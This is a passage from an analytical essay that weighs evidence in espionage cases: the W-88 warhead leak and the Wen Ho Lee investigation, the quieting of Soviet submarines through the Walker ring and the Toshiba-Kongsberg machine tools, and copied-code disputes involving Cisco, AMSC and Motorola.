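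After four meetings, the group agreed on nine bullet points, dated 8 September 1995. Its members argued over individual words, and one dissented from two points. *The Predicate* reports as much of the main conclusions as the censors allowed. The group concluded that China had obtained some classified information, which helped by showing what was achievable and which approaches to avoid, but that China's advance "may have occurred indigenously". These conclusions are compatible, because a team can pick up a useful hint and still do nearly all the work itself.

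The FBI never received the nine points. Energy Department intelligence officials omitted them when they briefed the bureau on 31 October 1995, and no weapons designer attended. The Bellows team concluded that the officials had presented one person's view as the unanimous view of the group. Deletions hide exactly what the officials said, but the loss they described was much larger than the one the designers had identified. As a result, the team wrote, the FBI investigated "the wrong crime" from May 1996 until early 1999.

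Some warnings did reach the FBI. In August 1995 an agent in New Mexico reported second-hand that people at the CIA and at Livermore, the other main design laboratory, thought China could reasonably have done the work alone. In October he passed on a summary of the experts' conclusions, which said that China's doing so was possible but not probable, and that nobody could limit a leak to any one laboratory or organisation. The FBI did not follow up either message.

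In July 1996 the FBI suspended its investigation because the CIA had doubts about the walk-in. It resumed the investigation after Trulock's office reaffirmed its analysis on 19 August. A few weeks later an Energy Department scientist told agents that the Navy and its contractors would also have had plans of the W-88, because the weapon was in service. The agents recorded this but did not change their investigation.

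A year later, the CIA attached a summary of the FBI's investigation to its own assessment of China's programme. The summary repeated the faulty briefing, and readers could easily take it for independent confirmation by a second agency, although the summary and the investigation came from the same source. The Bellows team called this "an amazing example of circular reasoning".

### How the search reached Wen Ho Lee

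The Energy Department started its own inquiry in September 1995. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, another chapter of the Bellows report, describes a small effort. Over eight months, two investigators, one of them on loan from the FBI, interviewed three people and spent about two weeks reviewing records at Los Alamos and two at Livermore. At Los Alamos they listed 70 employees who had travelled to China, then identified those who also had access to the W-88.

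The same data had gone to many places besides Los Alamos, including the Navy, private contractors and Sandia, the laboratory that turned the design into a usable weapon. This would have been a sensible way to search Los Alamos only if other evidence had pointed there. The investigators did not review Sandia's staff or the Energy Department's headquarters. They avoided most of the scientists who could have told them how widely the data had spread, for fear of alerting the spy. The FBI agent listed several sites that still needed checking, but somebody cut them from the final report.

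Lee's name was in the department's files on the case by June 1995, before the inquiry began. The FBI had already looked into him in an espionage case in 1982–84. According to a 1999 statement in the records of the U.S. Congress, his wife, Sylvia, had made aggressive efforts to involve herself with visiting Chinese delegations.

The final report, delivered on 28 May 1996, named Lee as the only person found to have had "opportunity, motivation and LEGITIMATE access". The Bellows team pointed out that other people had also worked on the W-88 and travelled to China, and so had the same access and opportunity. For a motive, the inquiry suggested that Lee wanted to raise his standing with senior Chinese officials, which could be said of almost any spy. Two days after the report was delivered, the FBI opened a full investigation of Lee and his wife, but not of the other employees who had access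 and had travelled to China.

FAS's *September 2000 News* (2000) carries a press account in which Trulock narrowed his list to a dozen scientists in the weapons design division. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the leak came from Los Alamos and that, if it did, one of those twelve was certainly responsible. Each would then have, on average, about a 4% chance of being the source. To raise that to even 50% for one of them, investigators would have needed evidence about 23 times as likely if he was guilty as if he was innocent. Evidence of access and travel couldn't be that strong, because others on the list had the same access and had also traveled.

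Lee's history and his wife's contacts set him apart, and the Bellows team agreed that he deserved investigation. But the team objected that the inquiry should have identified a number of suspects and had instead produced only the Lees.

Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, told senators that every discussion of Lee's motive "came down to ethnicity". In the press account, he says that investigators had accepted "the conventional wisdom that the Chinese would only recruit an ethnic Chinese". The Bellows team found no evidence of racial bias and attributed the focus on Lee to investigators carelessly ruling out other suspects and to the suspicion already attached to him. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, but if Vrooman's is, the investigators treated ethnicity as strong evidence without checking whether it was.

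### The case in court

In March 1999, *China Stole Nuclear Secrets From Los Alamos, U.S. Officials Say* (Risen and Gerth, 1999) presented the inference as established fact, reporting in the New York Times that China had made its leap with secrets stolen from an American laboratory. Los Alamos fired Lee two days later. Investigators then discovered that he had copied many weapons files to an unsecured computer and to tapes.

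In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee on 59 counts, all concerning the mishandling of nuclear information. Judge James Parker refused bail. On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count and went free, and Parker told him, "I was led astray last December by the executive branch". The Congressional Research Service (2000) describes Lee's case as a result of the investigation into Chinese espionage but unrelated to it. Purdy writes in *The Making of a Suspect* (2001) that prosecutors were never able to connect Lee to espionage.

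Experts disagreed about how dangerous the copied files were. Stephen Younger, a government weapons scientist, testified that in the wrong hands they could "change the global strategic balance". Richter, who had helped to start the affair, thought this was misleading. He accepted that some of the files were highly sensitive and that one showed part of the W-88. But he told senators that other nuclear powers already knew how to build weapons in their own way, and would probably find the American method interesting but not use it.

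In any case, Lee made the tapes in the 1990s, so they can't have been the source of a Chinese paper written in 1988.

Nobody has publicly identified the real source. In April 1999 the FBI widened its search beyond Los Alamos, and during 2000 it shifted its attention to missile secrets and to the Pentagon and its contractors. *Trulock Is Source of Botched Lee Case*, an opinion column in The Nation, suggests this may have been because the walk-in document contained errors that pointed to two other laboratories. If that is correct, the errors were far more useful than lists of travellers. A mistake in a warhead description can identify the leaked version, as the logo and pictures did for Su Bin's copy of the F-35 test plan.

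Investigators might have made this comparison years earlier. FBI headquarters had a copy of the document but, according to the Justice Department, never showed it to the agent running the case.

### The Cox Report and the damage assessment

Congress set up the Cox Committee, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, in 1998 to look into satellite launches on Chinese rockets. It began examining the nuclear laboratories only that autumn. The intelligence agencies finished a separate damage assessment in April 1999, which a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed. The committee published its declassified report a month later. The table compares the committee's report with the agencies' conclusions, as given in the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*.

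| Question | Cox Committee | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| What did China obtain? | Classified information on seven warheads, including the W-88 | "At least basic design information" on several modern reentry vehicles, including the W-88's |
| Did it obtain blueprints? | It "may have" | "We do not know" |
| Did the information help? | It saved China "years of effort and resources" | It "probably accelerated" work on future weapons |
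| Could China have done it alone? | No, it had held too few tests | "The relative contribution of each" source "cannot be determined" |
| Would China copy American warheads? | It would use elements of them, perhaps without exact replicas | It was more likely to use the information in its own designs |

The two agree more than the public quarrel suggested. Both accept that China stole secrets and benefited from them. But the agencies also listed contacts with foreign scientists, conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified information and China's own work, and declined to say how much each had contributed. They also said the collection effort had not yet led to "any apparent modernization" of China's deployed missiles.

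The committee acknowledged that the help was hard to measure "because so much is unknown". It still claimed that China had saved years, but it did not publish an estimate of how long China would have taken alone.

John Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, thought that some of its claims would not stand up to scrutiny. In *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, he writes that the only design data certainly lost concerned the W-88 and the W-70, an older neutron bomb, and that China had classified information about four other warheads but not their designs. He supported the committee's call for better security, but says that it relied on a few witnesses without the technical background to judge the significance of the losses.

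Cirincione counts three witnesses on nuclear espionage, including Trulock. Congress and the FBI had therefore both relied on Trulock's office, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

### Panofsky's critique and the committee's case

The most detailed criticism of the committee's report came from Stanford University in December 1999. In *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky examined the nuclear claims one at a time and argued that the committee had not traced any Chinese weapon to an American source. China had tested a device that possibly used similar principles to the W-88, but he believed it was larger and "not even remotely a copy". He thought it extremely improbable that anyone could copy a specific warhead without drawings.

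Panofsky accepted that China could have used the basic ideas to improve its own designs, and that the walk-in document, if genuine, was evidence of access to American secrets. But so many people and organisations held information about the W-88 that the source of the leak "has not been localized".

Garwin had another reason to doubt that China would copy the W-88. Its slim cone gives it the accuracy to destroy missile silos, but China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States and meant them for retaliation against cities. China would have given up a lot for accuracy it didn't need. This is a good argument against an exact copy but not against China borrowing an idea or two.

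The committee's best-known argument was that China had held too few nuclear tests to develop advanced warheads alone. It had held only 45 by 1996, against about 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Americans tested many kinds of weapon and had to find out what was possible, whereas a later developer already knows that small warheads work. Garwin notes that Britain also held 45 tests, but it had American help from 1958, so its record doesn't prove that 45 are enough without help.

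The committee's better defence was that it could not publish all its evidence, because the Clinton administration kept parts of the committee's report secret. The Stanford reviewers acknowledged that these parts might contain some of the missing support. The committee had also written that China might not build exact replicas, so Panofsky's point about copying is a stronger objection to Cox's talk of a "knock-off" than to the report itself. Even Spratt, who disliked much of the report, wrote that China had tested "a W-88 derivative".

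Panofsky's other main argument was that a new warhead needs testing, which China had promised to stop. He thought it extremely unlikely that the DF-31, a mobile missile that first flew in 1999, would carry a new and untested warhead. His argument left open whether China had already tested a new warhead before it stopped testing in 1996.

### How much was China's own work?

Hui Zhang, a Chinese-born researcher at Harvard's Belfer Center, published *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapons Development and Testing* in 2026, drawing on what he describes as unique access to Chinese information. According to Schneider, Zhang describes two small warheads that China had developed and tested by 1996, one for the DF-31 and one for the later DF-41. If Zhang is right, Panofsky and many other outsiders underestimated China's progress.

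According to Zhang, the first of the two warheads, which China tested in 1992, had a round first stage. Only the second, which China developed between 1992 and 1996, had an oval one. This complicates the original suspicion, because at least one test from the period that alarmed American analysts would have involved a warhead without the oval first stage that recalled the W-88.

Zhang largely denies that espionage brought China significant benefits. Schneider, who wants the United States to resume nuclear testing, disagrees. He thinks the two warheads could be Chinese versions of the W-88 and the older American W-76. He relies mainly on the thefts described in the Cox Report and on the warheads' similar performance. The thefts don't show that Chinese designers used the data, and similar performance is only a functional resemblance.

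Zhang's account has weaknesses too. Chinese weapons scientists have a strong incentive to present the work as their own. Some may not know whether they had foreign help, since an intelligence service can pass on a useful figure without revealing its source.

Later developments support Zhang's view of Chinese ability. In 2023 the head of US Strategic Command said that a version of the DF-31 could reach the United States with several warheads, which would have to be small. The suspicion of 1992 began with officials who doubted that Chinese scientists could make such warheads, a doubt that now looks poorly founded. But Chinese skill doesn't explain how a secret American measurement got into the 1988 paper. China's design records from the late 1980s and early 1990s might show whether its designers changed their approach after China obtained the measurement.

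## Quieter Soviet submarines, the Walker spy ring and the Toshiba machine tools

In the 1970s the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines across the oceans by the noise they made. By the mid-1980s the newest ones were so quiet that the Navy struggled to track them. American officials wanted to know how the Soviet Union had caught up, and two leaks came to light that might explain it. In 1985 the FBI arrested John Walker, a former Navy communications specialist who had sold secrets to Moscow since 1967. In early 1987 it emerged that a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, and a Norwegian one, Kongsberg, had illegally sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers.

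Investigators in the W-88 inquiry had one leak and never found its source. In the submarine case, both sources were known, and the dispute was over which leak, if either, had made the submarines quieter. The milling machines arrived too late to explain most of the improvement, but Walker spied for so long that dates can hardly rule out his information as a cause of any of it.

### Where a submarine's noise comes from

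Navies find submarines mainly by listening, with microphones on the seabed or on long cables towed behind ships. A submarine's noise comes from its machinery, its propeller and the water flowing around its hull. Around 1977, one towed cable picked up a submarine in the Pacific 6,000 kilometres away, according to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988), a Norwegian study of the Toshiba affair.

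A nuclear submarine's reactor cooling pumps, turbines and gears vibrate. If they are bolted straight to the hull, the vibration passes through it into the sea. Flexible mountings absorb much of the vibration. In the early 1960s, American designers went further and put the machinery on a raft, a platform with its own flexible mountings. Soviet designers probably did not do this until the Victor III, an attack submarine that appeared in 1978.

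Propellers make noise in two main ways. A fast-turning propeller creates bubbles that collapse noisily, which engineers call cavitation. The blades also cut through the submarine's own wake, which is uneven because the tower and fins disturb the water. The force on each blade changes as it passes through a disturbed patch, and this produces a slow, regular beat that carries a long way. Some submarines have sickle-shaped blades, reportedly to reduce this beat, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987). A curved blade enters the disturbed patch gradually, so the force on it changes more smoothly.

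Such a curve is hard to cut accurately by hand, and small imperfections can make noise. A computer-controlled machine can follow a mathematically defined shape and repeat it on every blade. Toshiba's largest machines could control nine axes of movement at once. Western export rules allowed the sale of machines with no more than two.

### What each leak could have supplied

Walker's ring revealed the location of American underwater detection equipment and much about how well it worked, according to an American source whom Wicken quotes. Soviet captains could have used this information to avoid the listening posts without making their submarines quieter. It could also have persuaded Moscow to spend money on silencing. The U.S. Naval Institute argues that the Soviet navy had known about silencing methods for years but did little with them until Walker's revelations forced it to accept how noisy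 its submarines were.

A submarine that is harder to find may be quieter or just better at hiding. Analysts can tell the two apart by measuring its sound. Admiral James Watkins, then head of the US Navy, told senators in 1984 that the Victor III class was quieter than the Navy had expected, which better hiding can't explain.

The machines Toshiba sold could have enabled the Soviet Union to make better propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists four nine-axis machines, each two storeys high, for $17.4 million, and four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million. Kongsberg provided computer controllers for the nine-axis machines. Both companies told their governments that they were exporting simpler equipment.

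The Toshiba machines could improve a submarine's propellers, but not its pumps, mountings or hull shape. Wicken infers from a 1985 Norwegian defence study that machinery was the main source of the noise that made nuclear submarines detectable. If so, even a perfect propeller would have solved only the smaller part of the problem.

### The timing test

A leak can explain an improvement only if the improvement came long enough afterward for someone to have used what leaked. The Soviet side ordered the nine-axis machines in April 1981, and they left Japan between December 1982 and June 1983. King's College London reports that two were installed by December 1983. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* quotes Kazuo Kumagai, who ran the Moscow office of the trading company that arranged the deal, as saying that installation and testing lasted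 until the autumn of 1984. The five-axis machines were working by the end of 1984.

The table uses December 1983, the date most favourable to the Toshiba explanation. The years for all classes except the Victor III come from Wicken.

| Class | Appeared | Could the machines explain why it was quiet from the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Victor III | 1978 | No, it came five years too early |
| Oscar | 1981 | No |
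| Typhoon | 1983 | No |
| Sierra | 1984 | Very unlikely, since the first one was seen in 1983 |
| Akula | 1985 | Unlikely, but possible if the propeller was fitted late |

Norman Polmar, an American naval analyst, told The Christian Science Monitor it was "highly unlikely" that the machines had helped to quiet the Sierra and Akula, because both had been launched by mid-1984. This argument is weaker for the Akula, because if two machines were working by December 1983, there were several months before its launch to cut a propeller, which took about 20 days. A shipyard can also change a propeller after launch.

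The Akula also had an improvement that the machines could have produced. Watkins said in 1984 that towed cables could still detect the Victor III, partly from the beat of its propeller. That beat was largely gone on the Akula. The Toshiba explanation is most plausible here, although a good handmade propeller could have had the same effect.

The dates are also consistent with the machines having made older submarines quieter. Wicken reports an American claim that US submarines followed a noisy Soviet one to its harbour and found it much quieter when it came out again. In April 1987, five Victor IIIs off the American east coast were reportedly harder to track than on earlier exercises. New propellers could explain both reports, but shipyards could also have replaced pumps and mountings during the same visits, and the Victor IIIs' captains may have learned to hide better.

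If new propellers had been the main cause, many older submarines should have become quieter at about the same time. Each nine-axis machine could finish roughly 12 to 17 propellers a year, so the four machines could have made well over a hundred by mid-1987. Western militaries attributed most of the improvement to new classes of submarine. This is only weak evidence against the Toshiba explanation, because the factory also made propellers for surface ships.

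Timing is much better at ruling out the machine tools as a cause than at confirming them. Machines that arrived in 1983 can't have quietened a submarine in 1978, so the likelihood ratio for that improvement is practically zero. A quieter submarine in 1986 is consistent with the sale, but it was likely to appear anyway. If, for illustration, the chance of one was 95% with the machines and 90% without them, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, which is almost no evidence.

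Walker passes the test for every class in the table, but only because he started spying as early as 1967. The long delay is a problem for the Walker explanation. In 1976, nine years after he began, American engineers expected the latest Delta missile submarines to be much quieter than earlier ones and found that they were not. Submarines take many years to design and build, so a delay of a decade is believable. But if the explanation allows a delay of any length, no date could count against it.

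### What officials claimed in 1987

John Lehman, the outgoing Navy secretary, told Congress in 1987 that the new Soviet submarines were barely louder than those the US Navy had been planning a few years earlier. He put much of the blame on Walker. According to Wicken, other senior Pentagon officials, including the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, blamed the milling machines. Some politicians claimed that the machines alone had cut Soviet submarine noise to a twentieth.

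Norwegian defence researchers thought that many small changes had been halving Soviet submarine noise every three years. At that rate, it would fall to a twentieth in about 13 years without Toshiba's machine tools. The researchers' estimate and the twentyfold figure may not measure quite the same thing, but a reduction that large clearly didn't require a single dramatic cause.

The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba imports for up to five years. A Pentagon source told The Christian Science Monitor that a secret assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency and naval intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that countering the gains would cost the United States $25–30 billion over 15 to 20 years. King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion for the alleged damage, which is too wide for the figures to have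 rested on an agreed method.

Another problem with the $30 billion figure is that it is about what the U.S. Naval Institute gives as the cost of a whole new generation of antisubmarine equipment. The Navy would have needed much of that equipment anyway, because Soviet machinery and hulls were getting quieter too. The damage from the sale was only the cost it added, which would have been much harder to estimate.

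The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions, arguing that they would make allies less willing to cooperate on export controls. Even so, a fact sheet in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) treats it as fact that antisubmarine capability was lost "as a result of the diversion."

Several groups in Washington had a use for a large estimate. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a personal account by a CIA analyst, says that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for sharp increases in submarine funding. Others used them to stoke anger at Japan over the trade deficit. Wicken adds that the Pentagon office responsible for technology security wanted to stop Congress from loosening export controls, and that the affair illustrated its case perfectly. These motives don't make the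 claims false, but they help explain why so few of the people making them said much about the dates.

### The Soviet navy's own work

Polmar thought that Americans were looking for any excuse except that the Soviets had put "a lot of time, effort, and money" into quieter submarines. Some senior Navy officials held a similar view. Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars, who was responsible for submarine warfare, called the recent gains "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the Navy, said that the Soviets had mostly not stolen or bought their advances in quieting, hulls, speed and depth from the United States. He thought espionage and purchases had mattered in acoustics and production technology. His remarks were in print by January 1986, more than a year before the Toshiba sale became public, so he can't have been reacting to the scandal.

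The Soviet Union could design its own propellers. Soviet scientists published important work on quiet propellers between 1969 and 1974, according to Wicken. American yards still finished their propellers largely by hand, and experts in both Norway and the United States seem to have agreed that Soviet workers could make good ones the same way. But handwork was slow for a navy with some 300 submarines, so the Toshiba machines probably helped mainly by speeding up production. Polmar doubted that they had affected the newest submarine classes but expected them to "cause lots of problems" in the long run.

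The Soviet navy also seems to have changed its priorities around 1980. It launched only 20 submarines from 1980 to 1983, but introduced seven new classes in the first half of the decade. A navy that wanted quality more than numbers would do this whether or not it had a spy in the American fleet.

The three explanations may all be partly true. Walker may have shown Moscow that its submarines were too noisy, Soviet engineers may have solved most of the problem, and the Toshiba machines may have helped produce one part of the solution in quantity. In that case, there is no sensible way to divide the credit into percentages. Researchers could still learn from Soviet records when the navy ordered its designers to cut noise, and whether it gave intelligence from the United States as a reason.

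### How the blame moved from Walker to Toshiba

In June 1985, shortly after Walker's arrest, The Christian Science Monitor's *The contest for undersea supremacy* reported that Navy officers worried spies had helped the Soviet fleet improve. Some naval circles supposedly called the Victor IIIs "Walker submarines", according to The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III*. Two years later, much of the blame for the same improvement had shifted to Toshiba. The Victor III had been at sea since 1978, so the shift probably had more to do with which leak was in the news than with the submarine itself.

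People easily give a newly discovered leak too much credit, because they already have an improvement in mind and are looking for its cause. This may have happened during the investigation. King's College London gives two accounts of how the sale came to light. In one, Kumagai's letter to COCOM, the body that coordinated Western export controls, exposed it. In the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence. If the second account is right, the quieter submarines helped investigators find the sale, which would have made them more likely to see the sale as the cause.

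Toshiba suggested another leak. In September 1987 it published a report by its American lawyers, which said that Toshiba employees had seen French milling machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* quotes a US government source who replied that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". Watkins's testimony about the Victor III contradicts that claim. Toshiba had an interest in spreading the blame, but the head of the French company said that any such sale must have been in the 1970s, which could have been early enough to help with the Victor III.

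Norwegian police also found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987. Wicken thinks most of them were too simple to matter much, but a few were for five-axis and nine-axis machines. The eight Toshiba machines came too late to explain the early improvements, but other Western machine tools could still have contributed. Some may have arrived years earlier, and others may never have been discovered in the West.

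## Copied mistakes in Cisco, AMSC and Motorola software

Software companies can sometimes compare a rival's program with their own line by line, whereas analysts studying a Soviet submarine had little more than its sound. Mistakes are often the most useful thing to compare. Two good programmers may write similar code because it is the best way to do the job, but they are unlikely to misspell the same word in the same place.

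Cisco, AMSC and Motorola each accused a Chinese company of using their software. In all three cases the code was strong evidence of copying, but only emails, download records or witnesses showed who had copied it and how.

### Why a shared mistake is better evidence than a shared strength

Scholars of old manuscripts worked out this principle long before software existed, while trying to determine which handwritten copies of a book descend from which. A correct sentence shared by two manuscripts shows very little about how they are related, because both scribes may have had good originals, or one may have repaired a damaged sentence by working out what it had to mean. If both manuscripts leave out the same line or contain the same meaningless word, one scribe probably copied the other, or both used an earlier manuscript that already had the mistake.

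The best evidence of copying is a mistake too odd for two people to make independently and too trivial for a copyist to notice and correct. A misspelling in a programmer's note to colleagues is close to ideal. Common mistakes are weaker evidence because two people can easily make the same one independently. For example, scribes often skip a line because it ends with the same word as the line above, and programmers often write loops that run one time too many.

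A shared mistake also doesn't show who copied whom. Investigators need dates or records for that.

Some publishers plant mistakes deliberately. Accurate street maps of the same town should look much alike, so mapmakers have added invented streets and villages to catch copyists. Such an addition is a planted marker, a secret and harmless oddity that lets the owner recognise a copy. Its advantage over an accidental mistake is that the owner knows in advance what to look for, and so can't be accused of combing through thousands of similarities for a suspicious one.

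Rural Telephone Service, a small company in Kansas, put some fictitious people in its telephone directory. A rival publisher, Feist, later produced a directory with nearly 47,000 entries, of which 1,309 were identical to Rural's. Most of those matches prove little, because both companies were listing real people with real numbers, but four were people Rural had made up, which proved that Feist had copied. The US Supreme Court still ruled in 1991 that the copying was lawful, because copyright does not protect plain facts such as names and numbers.

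A marker can also fail as proof of copying if the invented detail becomes real. In the 1930s an American mapmaker, General Drafting, invented a hamlet called Agloe in New York State. Somebody then opened a shop on the spot and named it the Agloe General Store, after the name on the map. When Agloe appeared on a Rand McNally map, it looked as if Rand McNally had copied it, but the company could reply that the place existed.

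### Cisco and Huawei

Cisco makes routers, which direct internet traffic. In January 2003 it sued Huawei, a Chinese competitor, in a federal court in Texas. *Cisco sues Chinese company; alleges IOS copying* (Waters, 2003) reports that Cisco accused Huawei of copying the source code of its router software, IOS, and parts of its manuals. According to Converge Digest's *Cisco and Huawei Stay Litigation*, Cisco claimed that Huawei's software contained text, file names "and even bugs" identical to those in IOS.

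Cisco also complained about similarities in Huawei's commands and help screens, but these were weaker evidence of stolen source code than the shared bugs, which nobody has a reason to imitate. Engineers trained on Cisco routers would find a Huawei router easier to use if it accepted the same commands, and a competitor can imitate both the commands and the help screens using a manual, without the source code.

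The court banned sales of the disputed products in June 2003. In October the companies suspended the case so that an independent expert could check the changes Huawei had made to its software. Cisco dropped the suit in 2004. ITWeb reports that by then Huawei had changed its commands, manuals, help screens and some of its source code, and had agreed to sell only the modified products. There was no trial, so no jury decided whether Huawei had copied the bugs.

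The expert's report stayed confidential until October 2012, when Cisco published extracts about a routine called STRCMP, which compares two pieces of text. Huawei's developers had plenty of alternatives, including three routines of their own, and the expert thought that choosing the same one as Cisco suggested access to Cisco's code. One reader commented that this was an odd thing to steal, since every standard library for the C programming language has such a routine. That does make the routine less valuable, but it also makes the match more informative, because Huawei had little need to use Cisco's version.

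The programmers' comments and the spacing were much better evidence. Both are there only for human readers. The expert found them exactly alike and concluded that someone had copied Cisco's code electronically and inserted it into Huawei's. A compiler discards comments and spacing when it turns source code into the machine instructions inside a router, so whoever copied them must have had the source code and could not have got them by taking apart a purchased router.

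The match can't show how the source code reached Huawei. A Huawei executive, Charles Ding, said in 2012 that the review had found no infringement and that the disputed code came from a third party and was already open on the internet. The extracts contradict his claim about infringement, since they include the conclusions that Huawei "misappropriated" the routine and that two Cisco library files had been "compromised". They don't refute his account of where the code came from, because a routine copied through a partner would have the same comments and spacing. The partner's delivery records, or an earlier copy on the internet, could have supported that account.

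Cisco chose the extracts, and none of them mentions the bugs or EIGRP, a Cisco method for choosing routes through a network. Cisco writes that Huawei had publicly admitted using EIGRP and said it had removed it before the review. Computerworld New Zealand's *Cisco accuses Huawei of misstating findings in 10-year-old litigation* reports only that Huawei's lawyers were reviewing what Cisco had published.

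### AMSC and the turbine that would not stop

The American company AMSC made electronics and software that control wind turbines. Its largest customer, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, abruptly stopped accepting its deliveries in March 2011. Riley and Vance (2012), in *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies*, report that in June three AMSC technicians climbed a Sinovel turbine in the Gobi Desert to look into a fault. AMSC had been testing new software there that was supposed to shut the turbine down when the test ended, but the blades were still turning several weeks later.

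The technicians copied the turbine's software and sent it to AMSC's research centre in Klagenfurt, Austria. It was an altered version of AMSC's software, and the engineers concluded that Sinovel must have the source code, which AMSC kept on a server with no internet connection. Unaltered AMSC code would not have been evidence of theft, because AMSC had put its own software in the turbine. AMSC had included the shutdown only to end the test, but its absence had worked rather like a planted marker.

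In July, investigators opened a Sinovel turbine at another site. Someone had replaced its AMSC power converter with a nearly identical one from a company chaired by Sinovel's president. The replacement ran an older version of AMSC's software, which Sinovel had obtained the year before and decrypted. The two turbines therefore suggest that Sinovel got the technology in at least two ways, one of which may not have needed help from anyone inside AMSC.

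Investigators could not identify the insider from the software. They narrowed the possibilities to three people in Klagenfurt, and logs showed that someone had loaded the altered code onto the turbine on 2 and 10 June. Two of the three were not in China then. The third, Dejan Karabasevic, was checking his company email from IP addresses that matched Sinovel's offices and wind farms.

AMSC's investigators narrowed a list by access and travel, as the search for the W-88 leak had, but they then found direct evidence. They recovered hundreds of messages between Karabasevic and Sinovel employees from his laptop, including one with the source code attached. His Beijing apartment contained a contract worth $1.7 million over six years, signed by Sinovel's president. Karabasevic confessed and pleaded guilty in Austria.

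The American prosecution relied on four turbines that Sinovel had supplied to Massachusetts customers in Fairhaven, Scituate and the Charlestown part of Boston. The Justice Department's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin* alleges that the turbines' software came from the stolen source code for the PM3000, a part of AMSC's control system. The turbines' owners and operators cooperated, so investigators didn't depend on Sinovel for access.

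The department didn't explain in its announcements how its examiners compared the software. They may have compiled AMSC's source code and checked the result against the files in the turbines, which is a standard method.

Sinovel offered two defences. In 2011 it said it had more than 800 engineers and five years of its own development, and did not need AMSC's secrets, according to Greentech Media's *AMSC Employee Pleads Guilty to Passing Code to Sinovel*. The software in the turbines was good evidence against that claim. At the trial, Sinovel argued that nothing showed Karabasevic had taken the code without authorisation, according to WGBH's *It was a company with a lot of promise* (2018). Comparing software cannot settle that question, because authorised and stolen copies are identical.

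A jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel in January 2018 of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud. The Justice Department's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets* describes how Sinovel recruited Karabasevic, how he secretly downloaded the source code from a computer in Wisconsin on 7 March 2011, and how software made from it ended up in turbines in Massachusetts. Without the turbines, the prosecutors would still have had evidence of the theft but much less proof that Sinovel used the code.

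### Motorola and Hytera

Motorola and Hytera both make two-way radios for police forces and other professional users. *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (Hamilton, 2024), a federal appeals court ruling, describes how Hytera was struggling in 2006 to build a digital radio as good as Motorola's. In 2007 Hytera's chief executive approached G.S. Kok, a Motorola engineer in Malaysia. When Kok arrived at Hytera, he was surprised that three years of work had not produced even a prototype. Two more Motorola engineers followed him, and by 2010 Hytera was selling digital radios that worked just like Motorola's.

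That sudden improvement was weak evidence of theft, since lawfully hired experts could also have produced it. Some similarity between the two companies' radios was inevitable because both had to follow DMR, a public standard that lets different brands communicate.

Minor coding errors in Motorola's software appeared in exactly the same places in Hytera's. In a 2020 order, the trial judge, Charles Norgle, also noted "identical misspellings", according to Urgent Communications' *Judge sides with Motorola Solutions, denies Hytera request for retrial, reduced damages*. Following the DMR standard could lead both companies' radios to send the same kind of message, but it is unlikely to make their programmers misspell the same words.

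At the trial, Hytera's lawyers admitted that the three engineers had taken thousands of documents, but called the engineers "bad apples" who had told no one else at Hytera where the material came from. The court in the Altai case had accepted a similar defence. The code alone could not disprove Hytera's claim, because it would contain the same errors however many people knew its source.

Other records made the defence very hard to believe. One of the engineers, Y.T. Kok, was secretly on Hytera's payroll while he still worked for Motorola. Hamilton writes that Hytera asked Y.T. Kok in June 2008 for help with particular problems in its radios, and that he responded by copying more than a hundred Motorola documents. That month G.S. Kok wrote that they needed to rewrite software "to look different from Motorola". Hytera's engineers also passed around technical documents that still had Motorola's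 logo on them.

The jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million, which Norgle later reduced to $543.7 million. On appeal, Hytera no longer denied the theft and disputed only the damages. It pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge in 2025, and the Justice Department's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026) reports its sentence. The department's *Plea Agreement* still let Hytera dispute whether the information the government listed was secret, a question that matching code doesn't answer.

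### What happened when Hytera cleaned up its code

Shortly after the verdict in February 2020, Hytera started to redesign its radios. It released the new H-Series in October 2021 and said it had redesigned the radios "from the ground up" in a "clean room". In a clean room, one team describes what a program should do and another, which has never seen the original, writes new code. Altai had done something similar with the eight programmers who rewrote OSCAR.

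Hytera had started from an existing program that its own expert admitted was "not clean". *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2025) describes how Hytera's engineers removed more than 500,000 of about 1.3 million lines and added more than 300,000. Only one of the five teams worked in isolation. The others included people who knew the old code, and several could still open it on a company server.

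Steven Wicker, Motorola's expert, found many changes that made the copying harder to see but left the software working in the same way:

- new names for functions, sometimes by little more than find and replace
- deletion of the notes recording earlier revisions
- simpler arrangements of the same data
- instructions moved from one file into another

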